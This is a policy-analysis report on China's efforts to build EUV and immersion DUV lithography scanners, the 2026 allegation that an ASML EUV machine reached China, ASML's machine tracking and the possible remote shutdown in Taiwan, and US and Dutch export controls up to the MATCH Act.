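The other way compares machines. AI Futures Project judges the Shenzhen prototype to be about as advanced as the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. From those, it took ASML another 12 to 14 years to reach 5 nm production:

- 2025 + 12 = 2037
- 2025 + 14 = 2039

The industry's work on immersion DUV also has two possible starting points. Nikon delivered the first DUV scanner for research in 1988, 30 years before TSMC began making 7 nm chips on immersion machines. ASML sold its first DUV scanner in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm production. The Chinese counterpart is Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the country's oldest scanner maker, which was founded in 2002 and released its first 248 nm scanner in 2011.

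The forecast compares ASML's machines with an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up linked to Huawei. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was testing the scanner in 2025. It seems to be at about ASML's 2007 level. From 2007, ASML took 8 years to build a scanner capable of 7 nm, and TSMC took 11 years to start 7 nm production.

| Technology | Method | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
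| EUV, 5 nm | Industry history | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Stage of the machine | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | Industry history | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | Stage of the machine | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |

AI Futures Project uses these ranges to estimate dates in the late 2030s for EUV and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV. It expects other considerations to shift these dates, and says anyone who predicts either milestone for the 2020s should give strong reasons.

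### How far to trust the method

The two methods agree quite well, but this is weaker support than it looks because both rely on ASML. If ASML was unusually slow or lucky, both results are wrong in the same direction. ASML is also the only company that succeeded, while Nikon and Canon worked on EUV for years and gave up. A forecast based on ASML alone therefore leaves out the possibility that a project never succeeds.

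The starting dates are also debatable. Choosing 2015 or 2021 changes the result by six years. Chinese institutes had studied EUV optics even before 2015, and counting from 2008, when a new state programme for lithography began, would give 2031.

Matching the prototype to an ASML machine is just as uncertain. By 2008, American chipmakers had used one of ASML's demonstration machines to print a layer of a working test chip, which the Shenzhen prototype had not done by the end of 2025. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. If that machine is the better match, the remaining time is 19 years and the estimate becomes 2044. But the Shenzhen team may be able to improve its machine faster than ASML did.

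China has several advantages that ASML lacked when it developed EUV. ASML had to find out whether the technology could work at all, and tried xenon as the fuel for its plasma before settling on tin. China already knows that EUV works with tin, and can draw on decades of published research. It also has far more money behind the effort. The third phase of its national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its stated targets. ASML's suppliers didn't know whether EUV would ever be profitable, while Chinese firms might find buyers for more than 100 machines a year.

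AI could speed up the research too. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can help write, and better simulations could replace some experiments. How much time this would save depends on how much of the work is physical. Suppose half of the 12 remaining years goes into design, software and analysis, and half into polishing mirrors, building parts and testing them. If AI makes the first half four times as fast, the total falls to

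6 / 4 + 6 = 7.5 years,

which would mean 2032 or 2033 instead of 2037. An infinitely fast AI researcher would still leave six years, unless it also found ways to need fewer tests or ran automated laboratories that do them faster. The split is a guess, and AI Futures Project treats the size of this effect as a large open question. AI is improving so fast that it seems the most likely reason for the forecast to prove too late.

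The strongest reason to expect a later date is that China's suppliers are less established. Zeiss and Trumpf were leading companies before EUV began, whereas many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university projects. Chinese producers also lag in photoresist. They have less than 1 per cent of the market for resist used in ordinary DUV machines, and they have barely started on resist for EUV. If a Chinese scanner needed Japanese resist, China would still depend on a foreign government's permission.

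ASML also had better customers to learn from. TSMC's engineers could tell whether the scanner or another step had caused a bad wafer, and SMIC has less experience diagnosing such problems. Chinese fabs have also been reluctant to test domestic scanners. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in its fab.

The late 2030s are a sensible central estimate for volume chip production on Chinese EUV machines, with a range of at least five years on either side. The insiders' date of 2030 refers to working chips from a prototype, so it is consistent with this estimate. ASML's customers had such chips in 2008 and waited another 11 years for the first commercial ones.

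### The immersion scanners from Shanghai

A few weeks after the forecast, news from Shanghai seemed to make part of it out of date. On 27 July The Information, an American technology news site, reported that a state-backed company had begun mass-producing immersion DUV scanners and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A day later Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, citing one unnamed person. Aishengna has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital from two state-owned shareholders, and no website. It has taken over teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE.

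Later reports give different numbers of DUV machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines by the end of July. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) cites a September Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng would make 12 by the end of the year. Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address in Shanghai, so these may be different counts of the same machines.

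ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026 and plans to increase its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. China would make 4 to 9 per cent as many as ASML in 2026. If both met their plans for 2027, ASML would make about eight machines for every Chinese one.

The plan for 20 machines looks ambitious, because delays at local suppliers have already held back output and some critical parts come from Japan. The Financial Times also reported that Yuliangsheng uses Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss replied that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so any such lenses probably came from the second-hand market, which can't supply 20 machines a year for long. Huawei has invested in Chinese makers of lenses and light sources to close these gaps.

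Delivering all 20 on time would still not meet the forecast's milestone. The new scanner prints features for 28 nm chips in one exposure, but to reach 7 nm it needs multipatterning, which requires aligning each exposure very precisely with the last. Suppose a fab prints lines and gaps of 20 nanometres each by interleaving two exposures. If the second exposure is off by 2.5 nanometres, the gaps on either side of a line measure 17.5 and 22.5 nanometres. If it is off by 8 nanometres, they measure 12 and 28, and the chip will probably fail. ASML's best immersion scanners keep the error to 2.5 nanometres while exposing 330 wafers an hour. Nobody has published the Chinese machine's alignment error or hourly output.

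Chinese fabs are testing the machines on less complex chips first, TrendForce reports, and SMIC still relies on ASML for its production. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase told investors in July that yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs matter to a fab. Tom's Hardware adds that each scanner also needs a wafer-coating machine, a suitable resist and a laser before it can print anything.

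The news from Shanghai fits the forecast quite well. The Financial Times compared the Chinese machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which AI Futures Project dates to 2009. TSMC started 7 nm production nine years later. If China reaches the same stage in 2027, the same interval would put its 7 nm production in 2036, the late end of the range forecast for a machine at this stage. China could ramp up faster because its fabs can already make 7 nm chips on ASML's scanners. They can compare the two machines side by side, which ASML's customers could not do in 2009.

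Chinese fabs also have a new reason to try domestic machines. Since the end of 2025, the government has required them to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. A fab could meet much of this quota with etching and coating machines, which Chinese companies make far better than lithography machines, so the rule may not guarantee customers for the new scanners, although Tom's Hardware thinks it does. Chinese suppliers provided more than 40 per cent of etching and coating machines in 2025 but only 18 per cent of lithography equipment, mostly for older chips and for packaging.

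SMEE's products show how far the established part of the industry has come. In November it presented new scanners at a trade fair in Shanghai, according to iXBT's *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин* (2026). They use 248-nanometre light or an older, longer wavelength, and none is an immersion machine. SMEE says fabs have processed more than 10 million wafers on its equipment and that it controls the supply of the key components. It had earlier said that a 28 nm immersion scanner was in final tests with a customer, but it has not shown the machine in regular production.

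### What ASML, Washington and Chinese specialists expect

*中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！* (快科技, 2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November that China's advanced chipmaking was 10 to 15 years behind because it lacked EUV. He named optics, the light source, precise control and long-term stability as the real obstacles. Fouquet had given the same estimate in 2024. Either China has made no progress relative to ASML since then, or the estimate is too rough to reflect two years of progress.

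Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's semiconductor business, called 15 years a "reasonable assumption" for a Chinese EUV machine, but said progress there is hard to measure (Kyriasoglou and Engle, in *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*). UBS analysts expect it to take at least a decade. Fouquet and Rohmund know the technology better than almost anyone, but they have investors to reassure and an interest in continued sales to China. Fouquet argues that Chinese chipmakers have little reason to develop their own scanners while they can buy ASML's, according to 세계일보's *ASML “中 반도체 장비 국산화 멀어*.

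Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects China to move faster. In March he predicted entirely Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The EUV prediction is less bold than it sounds, because "pre-commercial" could have described ASML's EUV machines from 2006 until 2019, as AI Futures Project notes.

Before the Shenzhen prototype became known, the Washington think tank CSIS advised treating Chinese announcements with caution. Local governments and companies compete for Beijing's attention and money, which gives them a strong reason to exaggerate. Much of the funding also goes to projects that duplicate one another or continue for political reasons after they have failed technically. The advice is good for press releases and trade fairs, but it applies less well to the Shenzhen project, which its developers worked hard to keep secret.

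Some of the most sober assessments come from inside the Chinese industry. In a March article, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of the memory maker YMTC, the toolmaker Naura and the software company Empyrean described China's chip-equipment industry as "small, fragmented, and weak". They called for a national effort to create a Chinese ASML. Aishengna, which combines teams from two rival scanner makers, looks like a step in that direction. Analysts quoted by the state-run Global Times sound more confident, saying tighter foreign restrictions will speed up self-reliance.

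The article also proposed three targets, apparently for the five-year plan that runs to 2030: securing 28 nm production on Chinese equipment, making 14 nm production stable, and having an all-Chinese 7 nm line in trial operation. Large-scale 7 nm production would then follow in the early 2030s, near the early end of AI Futures Project's range for immersion DUV.

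## Has an EUV machine reached China? The 2026 allegation and how machines are tracked

In April 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders that he was concerned one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. Such a machine would give Chinese engineers a complete working model, whereas the Shenzhen team reportedly has recruits' knowledge and second-hand parts. ASML answered that it knows where every machine is. Nobody has published evidence for the allegation, and it is very unlikely that a whole machine reached China, though it is harder to rule out that EUV parts did.

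### The allegation and the answer

Bloomberg made the talks public in June. Its report, which Hindustan Times' *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip* reprinted, relies on people who asked not to be named. Lutnick raised the matter at a meeting that also covered ASML's investments in the United States. Afterwards ASML circulated a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". It listed 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 decommissioned. ASML told American officials that it knows the exact location of all 340, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*

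Senior US officials then made a narrower accusation, telling Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped to China components that could be used in an EUV machine, along with special equipment for transporting such machines. They would not show the evidence because its sources were sensitive, and they would not say whether they had seen any sign of a complete machine. They also declined to comment on why the government had not punished ASML if it had such evidence. ASML denied shipping to China any EUV machine, or any part or equipment "specially designed" for one.

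The need for secrecy is a reasonable excuse for publishing no evidence, since a shipping record can expose the person who supplied it. But the administration had a strong reason to publish, because it was pressing the Dutch to tighten their export controls and proof would have helped. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that American officials had voiced similar suspicions before without producing evidence. Some people briefed on the claim described it to The Economist as "unverified" yet "not unfounded", a description that could fit anything from a single informant's tip to a photograph.

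The Dutch government has not acted on the allegation. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, said in June that any investigation would be up to Dutch customs, and told The Economist on 2 July that there was none at that time. *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), an official's note from the next day, refers to the contents of Bloomberg's article as "geruchten" (rumours). A week later the minister told parliament, in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), that the authorities step in when there is reason to, and that there was currently no reason. He would not say whether the United States had shared any information, so it is unclear whether the Dutch had seen no evidence or had seen some and found it too weak.

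Nothing of substance has become public since then. *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia, 2026), from late November, reports only the June claim and ASML's denial. At the end of that month the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that European export controls were effective and had no loopholes, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026). He was arguing against new American restrictions at the time, so his statement was more a negotiating position than a finding.

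### A machine, its parts and older equipment

The officials also complained to Bloomberg about ASML's sales of DUV machines, including some that it had hurried to China before new controls took effect. Those shipments were legal. They may say something about ASML's attitude to export controls, but they are no evidence of an EUV machine in China. It is easier to judge the dispute with the claims separated:

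| Claim | Position under export controls | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete EUV machine is in China | Forbidden | A serial number, a photograph, or a Chinese chip that only EUV could have printed | Finding all 340 machines outside China |
| EUV parts or transport equipment went to China | Restricted if specially designed for EUV | Part numbers in shipping records, or on parts found in China | Nothing completely; an audit could clear ASML but not every supplier and dealer |
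| ASML sells DUV machines to China | Legal with a licence, or where none is needed | ASML's own accounts | Nobody disputes it |

Bloomberg wrote that ASML was left trying to prove a negative. For a whole machine, this is more feasible than it sounds, because the list of machines is finite. They are in the fabs and laboratories of a small number of companies, so inspectors could match every serial number in a few dozen visits. The inspectors would have to check all 340 machines, because if one were missing, a random check of 34 would have only a 10 per cent chance of picking it.

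Examining Chinese chips could also reveal an EUV machine, because chips made with one would lack the small alignment errors that multipatterning leaves. But this would not work if a laboratory had taken the machine apart to study it, because there would be no chips to examine.

The officials and ASML could both be right about the parts. Some of a scanner's pumps, cables, sensors and circuit boards could fit both DUV and EUV machines, and ASML could lawfully send such a part to China as a DUV spare. The part could then be used in an EUV system, as the officials say, even though ASML is right that it wasn't "specially designed" for one. The transport equipment is harder to explain this way unless it also fits DUV machines, and the officials have not said what it was.

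ASML's denial also covers only what ASML shipped. Some people The Economist consulted believe components could have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. American intelligence may also have detected signs of the Shenzhen project, which reportedly uses salvaged ASML parts, and mistaken them for evidence of a complete ASML machine. Nobody has said so publicly, but it would explain why the officials changed their claim from a machine to components.

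China buys DUV machines openly and in large numbers. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of them between 2024 and early 2026, and that over 300 are thought to be running in Chinese fabs. The Dutch government licenses the more capable models, which ASML (2024) lists as the NXT:2000i and its successors, along with the NXT:1970i and 1980i, for which it previously had to apply to Washington. In replies to Dutch television, ASML (2025) said that a supplier cannot judge which Chinese chipmakers should fall under export controls, because national security is a matter for governments. That fairly describes the law, but a company can still refuse a sale that its government allows.

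### How ASML keeps track of its machines

ASML bases its case on the machines' size, who can move them, a data connection, and their constant need for service.

An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes. Silicon Canals' *ASML in Veldhoven ships each EUV lithography machine in roughly 250 crates* adds that each one travels in several Boeing 747s. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, reports that some industry observers ridiculed the idea that one had slipped into China. A chipmaker would also notice the loss of a machine worth €200 million, so it would have to be part of the plot. But the average crate holds only

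180,000 kg / 250 = 720 kg,

which is ordinary air freight. The machine's bulk is a good argument against smuggling all of it and a poor one against smuggling a crate or two.

According to ASML's document, customers can't remove or relocate an EUV machine without ASML, because it needs special handling. This is credible if the machine has to work again, since someone must realign it to within nanometres. But someone who wants only the parts can handle most of them less carefully. Former ASML engineers also know the procedures, and some reportedly now work in Shenzhen.

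According to the document, ASML automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity". This would reveal a machine that stopped sending data, but that can happen for many innocent reasons. If each of the 314 machines were down for a tenth of the time, about 31 would be down on any given day. ASML can use the signal to decide which machines to check, but people on site have to confirm that a machine is still there. ASML's engineers visit the fabs regularly, so a machine would be unlikely to stay missing for long without someone at ASML knowing.

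The need for service makes it implausible that China is running a complete ASML machine in production. *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a 2024 Bloomberg report reprinted in the Bangkok Post, reports that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. But this doesn't rule out a stolen machine that engineers are taking apart to copy, because that machine wouldn't need to run.

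### What the tracking misses

The 26 decommissioned machines are the most obvious gap. A switched-off machine sends no data, and no fab would lose production if it disappeared. ASML says it knows where these machines are, but no public account describes who owns them, whether they are still whole, or what happened to any removed parts. It is also unclear whether the 340 include the demonstration machines that ASML began shipping in 2006.

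Individual parts are far harder to track than machines. Each of the 314 working machines has more than 100,000 components, which makes over 31 million in total, and worn ones are replaced all the time. ASML told The Economist that its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs. But Bangkok Post reports that some customers have joint service contracts and do part of the routine maintenance themselves, so ASML's staff may not see every old part leave. A part could then reach China through a scrap dealer.

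ASML's suppliers can also sell parts to other buyers. Zeiss's exclusive arrangement with ASML protects the most valuable parts, but a maker of vacuum pumps or valves usually has many other customers, and ASML's records would not show those sales.

A more basic problem is that ASML has a conflict of interest. It supplies the count, the locations and the monitoring data, and it would suffer badly if one of them turned out to be wrong. The Dutch government gives the public little help in checking them. In an exchange published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, a member asked how many ASML machines were operating in Russia. The government refused to give a number because a company's past exports are confidential business information.

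Governments can check more than the public can. EUV sales need an export licence, so the Dutch authorities know where ASML first sent each machine. The light sources come from San Diego, so Washington has its own record of how many have left the country. The total is also plausible. ASML's accounts show sales of about 300 EUV machines from 2018 to 2025, and the early models and those delivered in the first months of 2026 could make up the rest. None of these records proves where a machine is today, but a false count would have to match all of them, as well as the records of customers such as TSMC and Intel.

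On balance, ASML's evidence is strong for whole machines, especially those in use. For components, it has offered little more than a denial, and it probably couldn't offer much more.

### Turning off the machines in Taiwan

Governments also worry about the EUV machines in Taiwan, which an invader could seize without having to smuggle them anywhere. ASML has not published how many are in Taiwan, but TSMC has bought more EUV machines than any other chipmaker, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

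In May 2024 Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the machines. In the longer version in the Bangkok Post, two anonymous sources described US officials' private worries about an attack on Taiwan. Two others, also anonymous, said that the Dutch government had asked ASML about the threat, that ASML had reassured the government that it could disable the machines remotely, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

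According to these people, ASML can force a shut-off as part of the machines' regular servicing and updates. Some headlines, such as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct*, went further than Bloomberg's sources, who described a machine that stops, not one that destroys itself. ASML's 2026 document supports part of their account by confirming that the machines send data to ASML, but it does not confirm that ASML can send back a command that stops them.

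Nobody has said who may order the shutdown, whether TSMC's engineers could reverse it, or what happens if the connection fails, so it is unclear whether the switch would work. Taiwan's internet traffic runs mostly through undersea cables, which China could cut at the start of an invasion. ASML would have to act before that, perhaps on an uncertain warning. The machines could instead be set to stop automatically after losing contact for long enough, but then an ordinary network failure could halt the world's main supply of AI processors. Any remote switch also gives hackers a reason to break into ASML.

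In 2023 the US congressman Seth Moulton suggested that the United States might bomb TSMC's facilities if China invaded Taiwan, and Taiwan's government answered that it would defend the company against anyone. Taiwan News reported that in October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, had denied that there were plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its fabs. Chen also thought destroying the fabs was unnecessary, because TSMC cannot make advanced chips without components and equipment from abroad. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, similarly told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force."

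These statements are meant partly to deter China, so the people making them have a reason to sound certain. Deterrence would work only if China wanted the fabs. A government that invaded for other reasons might accept their loss, particularly since the United States and its allies would lose the same chips.

### What a seized machine would be worth

Chen and Liu are probably right about full production, but an invader could get some output from the machines for a while. The best available comparison is with DUV machines. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that yields in Chinese fabs would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. EUV machines need more upkeep, so their yields would presumably start to fall much sooner.

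An invader with many machines could strip some of them to keep others going. Suppose there are 100, that certain parts wear out after six months, and that those in the machines are on average half worn. If ASML sends no more, the parts have

100 × 3 = 300 machine-months

of life left. That would run all 100 machines for three months, or 20 of them for 15 months. The numbers are invented, and parts from different models don't always fit one another, but a few machines could clearly outlast the loss of service by a good deal. This assumes that the remote shut-off failed or that someone found a way around it, and that enough of TSMC's engineers stayed and cooperated.

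An invader who captured TSMC's fabs intact would run short of photoresist before masks. Fabs use up photoresist with every wafer, it keeps for only a limited time, and its main producers are Japanese. TSMC makes its masks in Taiwan, so the invader would probably find finished sets for current AI processors and could keep printing those designs. New designs would need mask blanks, which also come from Japan.

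The owner of a single EUV machine smuggled into China would have to make EUV masks without HOYA's or AGC's blanks and without Lasertec's inspection machines, and would have no other EUV machines to strip for parts.

The mirrors could be more useful to China than the rest of the machine. Poor optics reportedly hold back the Shenzhen prototype, and every ASML machine contains a finished set of mirrors from Zeiss. Chinese engineers could use these mirrors without learning to polish their own. They would still need to mount and align them to a fraction of a nanometre and keep them clean, and each set would equip only one machine. But a remote shut-off would not affect the mirrors, and 26 sets may be in machines that ASML no longer monitors online.

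## Export controls on lithography: from the withheld EUV licence of 2019 to the MATCH Act

No Chinese fab can lawfully buy an EUV machine, because the Dutch government has refused since 2019 to let ASML ship one to China. The Netherlands, the United States and Japan have since restricted the better DUV scanners as well. In early December 2026, leaders of the US Congress agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would extend the controls to every immersion scanner and to the servicing of those already in China.

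### Few makers and few governments

Export controls work poorly on goods that many countries make, because a buyer refused by one country can turn to another. Only the Netherlands and Japan make immersion scanners, and only the Netherlands makes EUV machines. Suppose, for illustration, that each country making a product had an independent 80 per cent chance of joining a ban. The chance that all of them joined would be 64 per cent with two countries (0.8^2) but about 11 per cent with ten (0.8^10).

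Because so few governments are involved, they can also settle the matter in private. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the usual forum for agreeing on lists of controlled exports, needs the consent of all its members, including Russia. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments therefore negotiated the DUV controls among themselves.

But the same concentration makes the United States dependent on the Dutch government. If the Dutch refuse to restrict exports, no other country can withhold the machines. The United States has to persuade them or extend its own law to Dutch machines, and it has done both.

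### From EUV to the older scanners

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. American officials wanted to stop the sale but could not forbid it, because US law then covered the machine only if American parts made up more than a quarter of its value. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The licence lapsed in 2019 and the machine never shipped.

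In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of American equipment to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. The rules cover processors at 16 or 14 nm and below, DRAM at about 18 nm and below, and flash memory with 128 or more layers. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to support those fabs. ASML could still ship DUV scanners from Veldhoven, so the United States pressed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt their own rules, which they did in 2023.

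| Date | Government | Machines | Buyers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV | All of China |
| October 2022 | United States | American chipmaking equipment | Fabs making advanced chips |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of equipment, including advanced immersion scanners | All of China |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i | All of China |
| Late 2023 | United States | NXT:1970i and 1980i | Fabs making advanced chips |
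| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over licensing of the NXT:1970i and 1980i | Case by case |
| December 2024 | United States | Many foreign-made tools, but not from the Netherlands or Japan | All of China or listed firms, depending on the tool |

The weak point in the controls was their treatment of the NXT:1980i lithography machine. SMIC needed a licence to buy one for its 7 nm lines, but a fab that said it made older chips could still buy the same machine without a licence.

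### How American law reaches a Dutch scanner

ASML assembles the NXT:1980i in Veldhoven with a lens from Zeiss in Germany and a laser from Cymer in San Diego. When a fab in Shanghai orders one, US law can apply to the sale in three ways, even though neither the seller nor the buyer is American.

One basis for American control over exports of a foreign-made scanner is the value of its American parts. If a €60 million scanner contains €9 million of American parts, their share is 15 per cent, below the usual threshold of 25 per cent, so the United States could not control its export on this basis. In late 2023 it lowered the threshold to zero for this class of scanner when the buyer makes advanced chips, so a single controlled American part became enough to bring the scanner under American export rules.

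The foreign direct product rule instead covers foreign goods made with the help of American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts. Newer versions also cover goods containing chips made this way. A scanner contains a lot of control electronics, and practically every fab that could have made the chips in them uses machines from the American firms Applied Materials, KLA or Lam Research. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concludes that the rule could legally cover any chipmaking equipment in the world.

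Washington could also forbid Cymer to export lasers for scanners bound for China, just as it can with EUV light sources.

The chip-based rule does not yet apply to this scanner because the United States exempts 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls. The MATCH Act would direct the government to end this exemption for any supplier country whose controls fell short of the American ones.

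The United States cannot cancel a Dutch licence, but it can fine ASML or cut it off from American parts. ASML also has plants in California and Connecticut and important American customers. It would almost certainly obey, but doing so could get it into trouble in China. IO+ reports that Beijing adopted decrees this year that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

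### What China bought under the controls

The Select Committee obtained sales data from ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam, which together have more than 80 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment. Its report of October 2025 found that Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. This was 39 per cent of the companies' revenue. China's share of the machines that ASML sold rose even faster:

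| China's share of ASML's unit sales | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry DUV (without water) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero once the Dutch restricted their export, but orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Fabs can also use the 1980i to make 7 nm chips, though less efficiently. The controls changed which scanners China bought and probably made it buy more, since its fabs had reason to stock up before the next round of controls.

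The committee also looked at sales to Chinese companies that were on an American restriction list at the time. The three American toolmakers' sales to these companies fell by 56 per cent between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. In 2024 Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion of equipment and ASML sold them $2.98 billion. The committee doesn't allege that any seller broke the law, because an American listing usually doesn't bind a Dutch or Japanese seller.

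The committee favours tighter controls, but its figures come from the companies and are probably sound. They are good evidence that the lists restrain American firms, but not that ASML took business from those firms, because none of them makes scanners. The complaint about unfair competition fits Tokyo Electron better.

Lists of companies also go out of date quickly. Lam's sales to listed companies fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, but its sales to all companies listed by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, because it sold far more to firms that Washington had not yet listed. The US government also licenses some sales to listed companies. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and the government approved 110 and denied 22. The committee thinks these were mostly for older kinds of equipment.

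### How many immersion scanners China has

Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that China has at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. The estimate must count only immersion machines, because ASML sold 418 lithography machines of all kinds in 2024 alone, and 59 per cent of them, about 247, went to China.

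AI Futures Project's figure of about 180 DUV machines imported from 2021 to 2024 seems to count immersion scanners as well. ASML's accounts show worldwide sales of 81, 125 and 129 of them in 2022, 2023 and 2024. With the committee's percentages, China's part was

0.26 × 81 + 0.45 × 125 + 0.70 × 129 ≈ 21 + 56 + 90 = 167,

and another 13 in 2021 would make 180.

The two figures are compatible because 340 is the number of machines now in China and 180 is what arrived in four years. If China had about 170 at the end of 2023, and some 90 of those had arrived since the start of 2021, then about 80 were already there. After the 90 that came in 2024, another 80 or so must have arrived in 2025 and 2026:

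80 before 2021 + 180 from 2021 to 2024 + 80 since = 340.

About half of the immersion scanners in China seem to have arrived after the Dutch began to restrict their export. This figure is rough because it leaves out retired machines and the few that Nikon sold, and the two estimates behind it may treat foreign-owned fabs in China differently.

### What the controls have cost China

Chinese fabs have to make their AI processors on these scanners by multipatterning. Industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times put the resulting yield at about 40 per cent, against a usual 80. A wafer has room for about 65 of the largest processors, so the fab gets

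65 × 0.4 = 26 working chips from a wafer instead of 65 × 0.8 = 52.

SMIC needs twice as many wafers as TSMC for each working chip. If a layer also takes three immersion exposures where EUV takes one, SMIC needs 3 × 2 = 6 times as many exposures of that layer per working chip. Each scanner is therefore worth much less to SMIC than to TSMC. Immersion cannot explain the whole difference in yield, because TSMC made 7 nm chips in volume on immersion scanners in 2018. SMIC has less experience, and is now trying to print even finer patterns with immersion scanners. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their chips any further with the tools they have.

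The Select Committee reports a US government estimate that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while American companies would install more than 14 million in the United States. A second forecast put Huawei's output at 800,000, still less than 6 per cent of the American number, and Huawei's chips are weaker. Limited access to scanners is only part of the reason, because China was also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. The second forecast projected that this shortage would cut Huawei's output to about 300,000 in 2026.

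Withholding EUV has clearly held China back, since its only alternative, multipatterning, is a poor substitute. It is harder to show that the later DUV controls have added much, because China bought so many scanners in the meantime.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026, and senators from both parties introduced a companion. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), has four main parts:

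- No supplier may sell an immersion scanner to anyone in China, however old or imprecise the model. Plants that foreign companies already own there are exempt.
- Five Chinese chipmakers may not buy equipment of any kind that US law can reach: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The same applies to China's own toolmakers and to any other Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips.
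- Anyone who services equipment at those companies needs a licence, which the government would refuse.
- Supplier countries have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. If they don't, the United States applies its own rules to their exports.

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the Commerce Department now decides case by case whether a subsidiary falls under the controls and whether to grant a licence. By naming the firms in a statute, the bill would automatically cover their subsidiaries, including any founded later.

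The House has since softened the text. For the Foreign Affairs Committee's session of 22 April, Baumgartner offered a substitute that gives allies 240 days (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to Amuse on X. In June, he proposed a similar text as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

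| | As introduced, April | Proposed for the defence bill, June |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Immersion scanners | All, named as such | By number on the US control list; apparently still all |
| Export licences | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |
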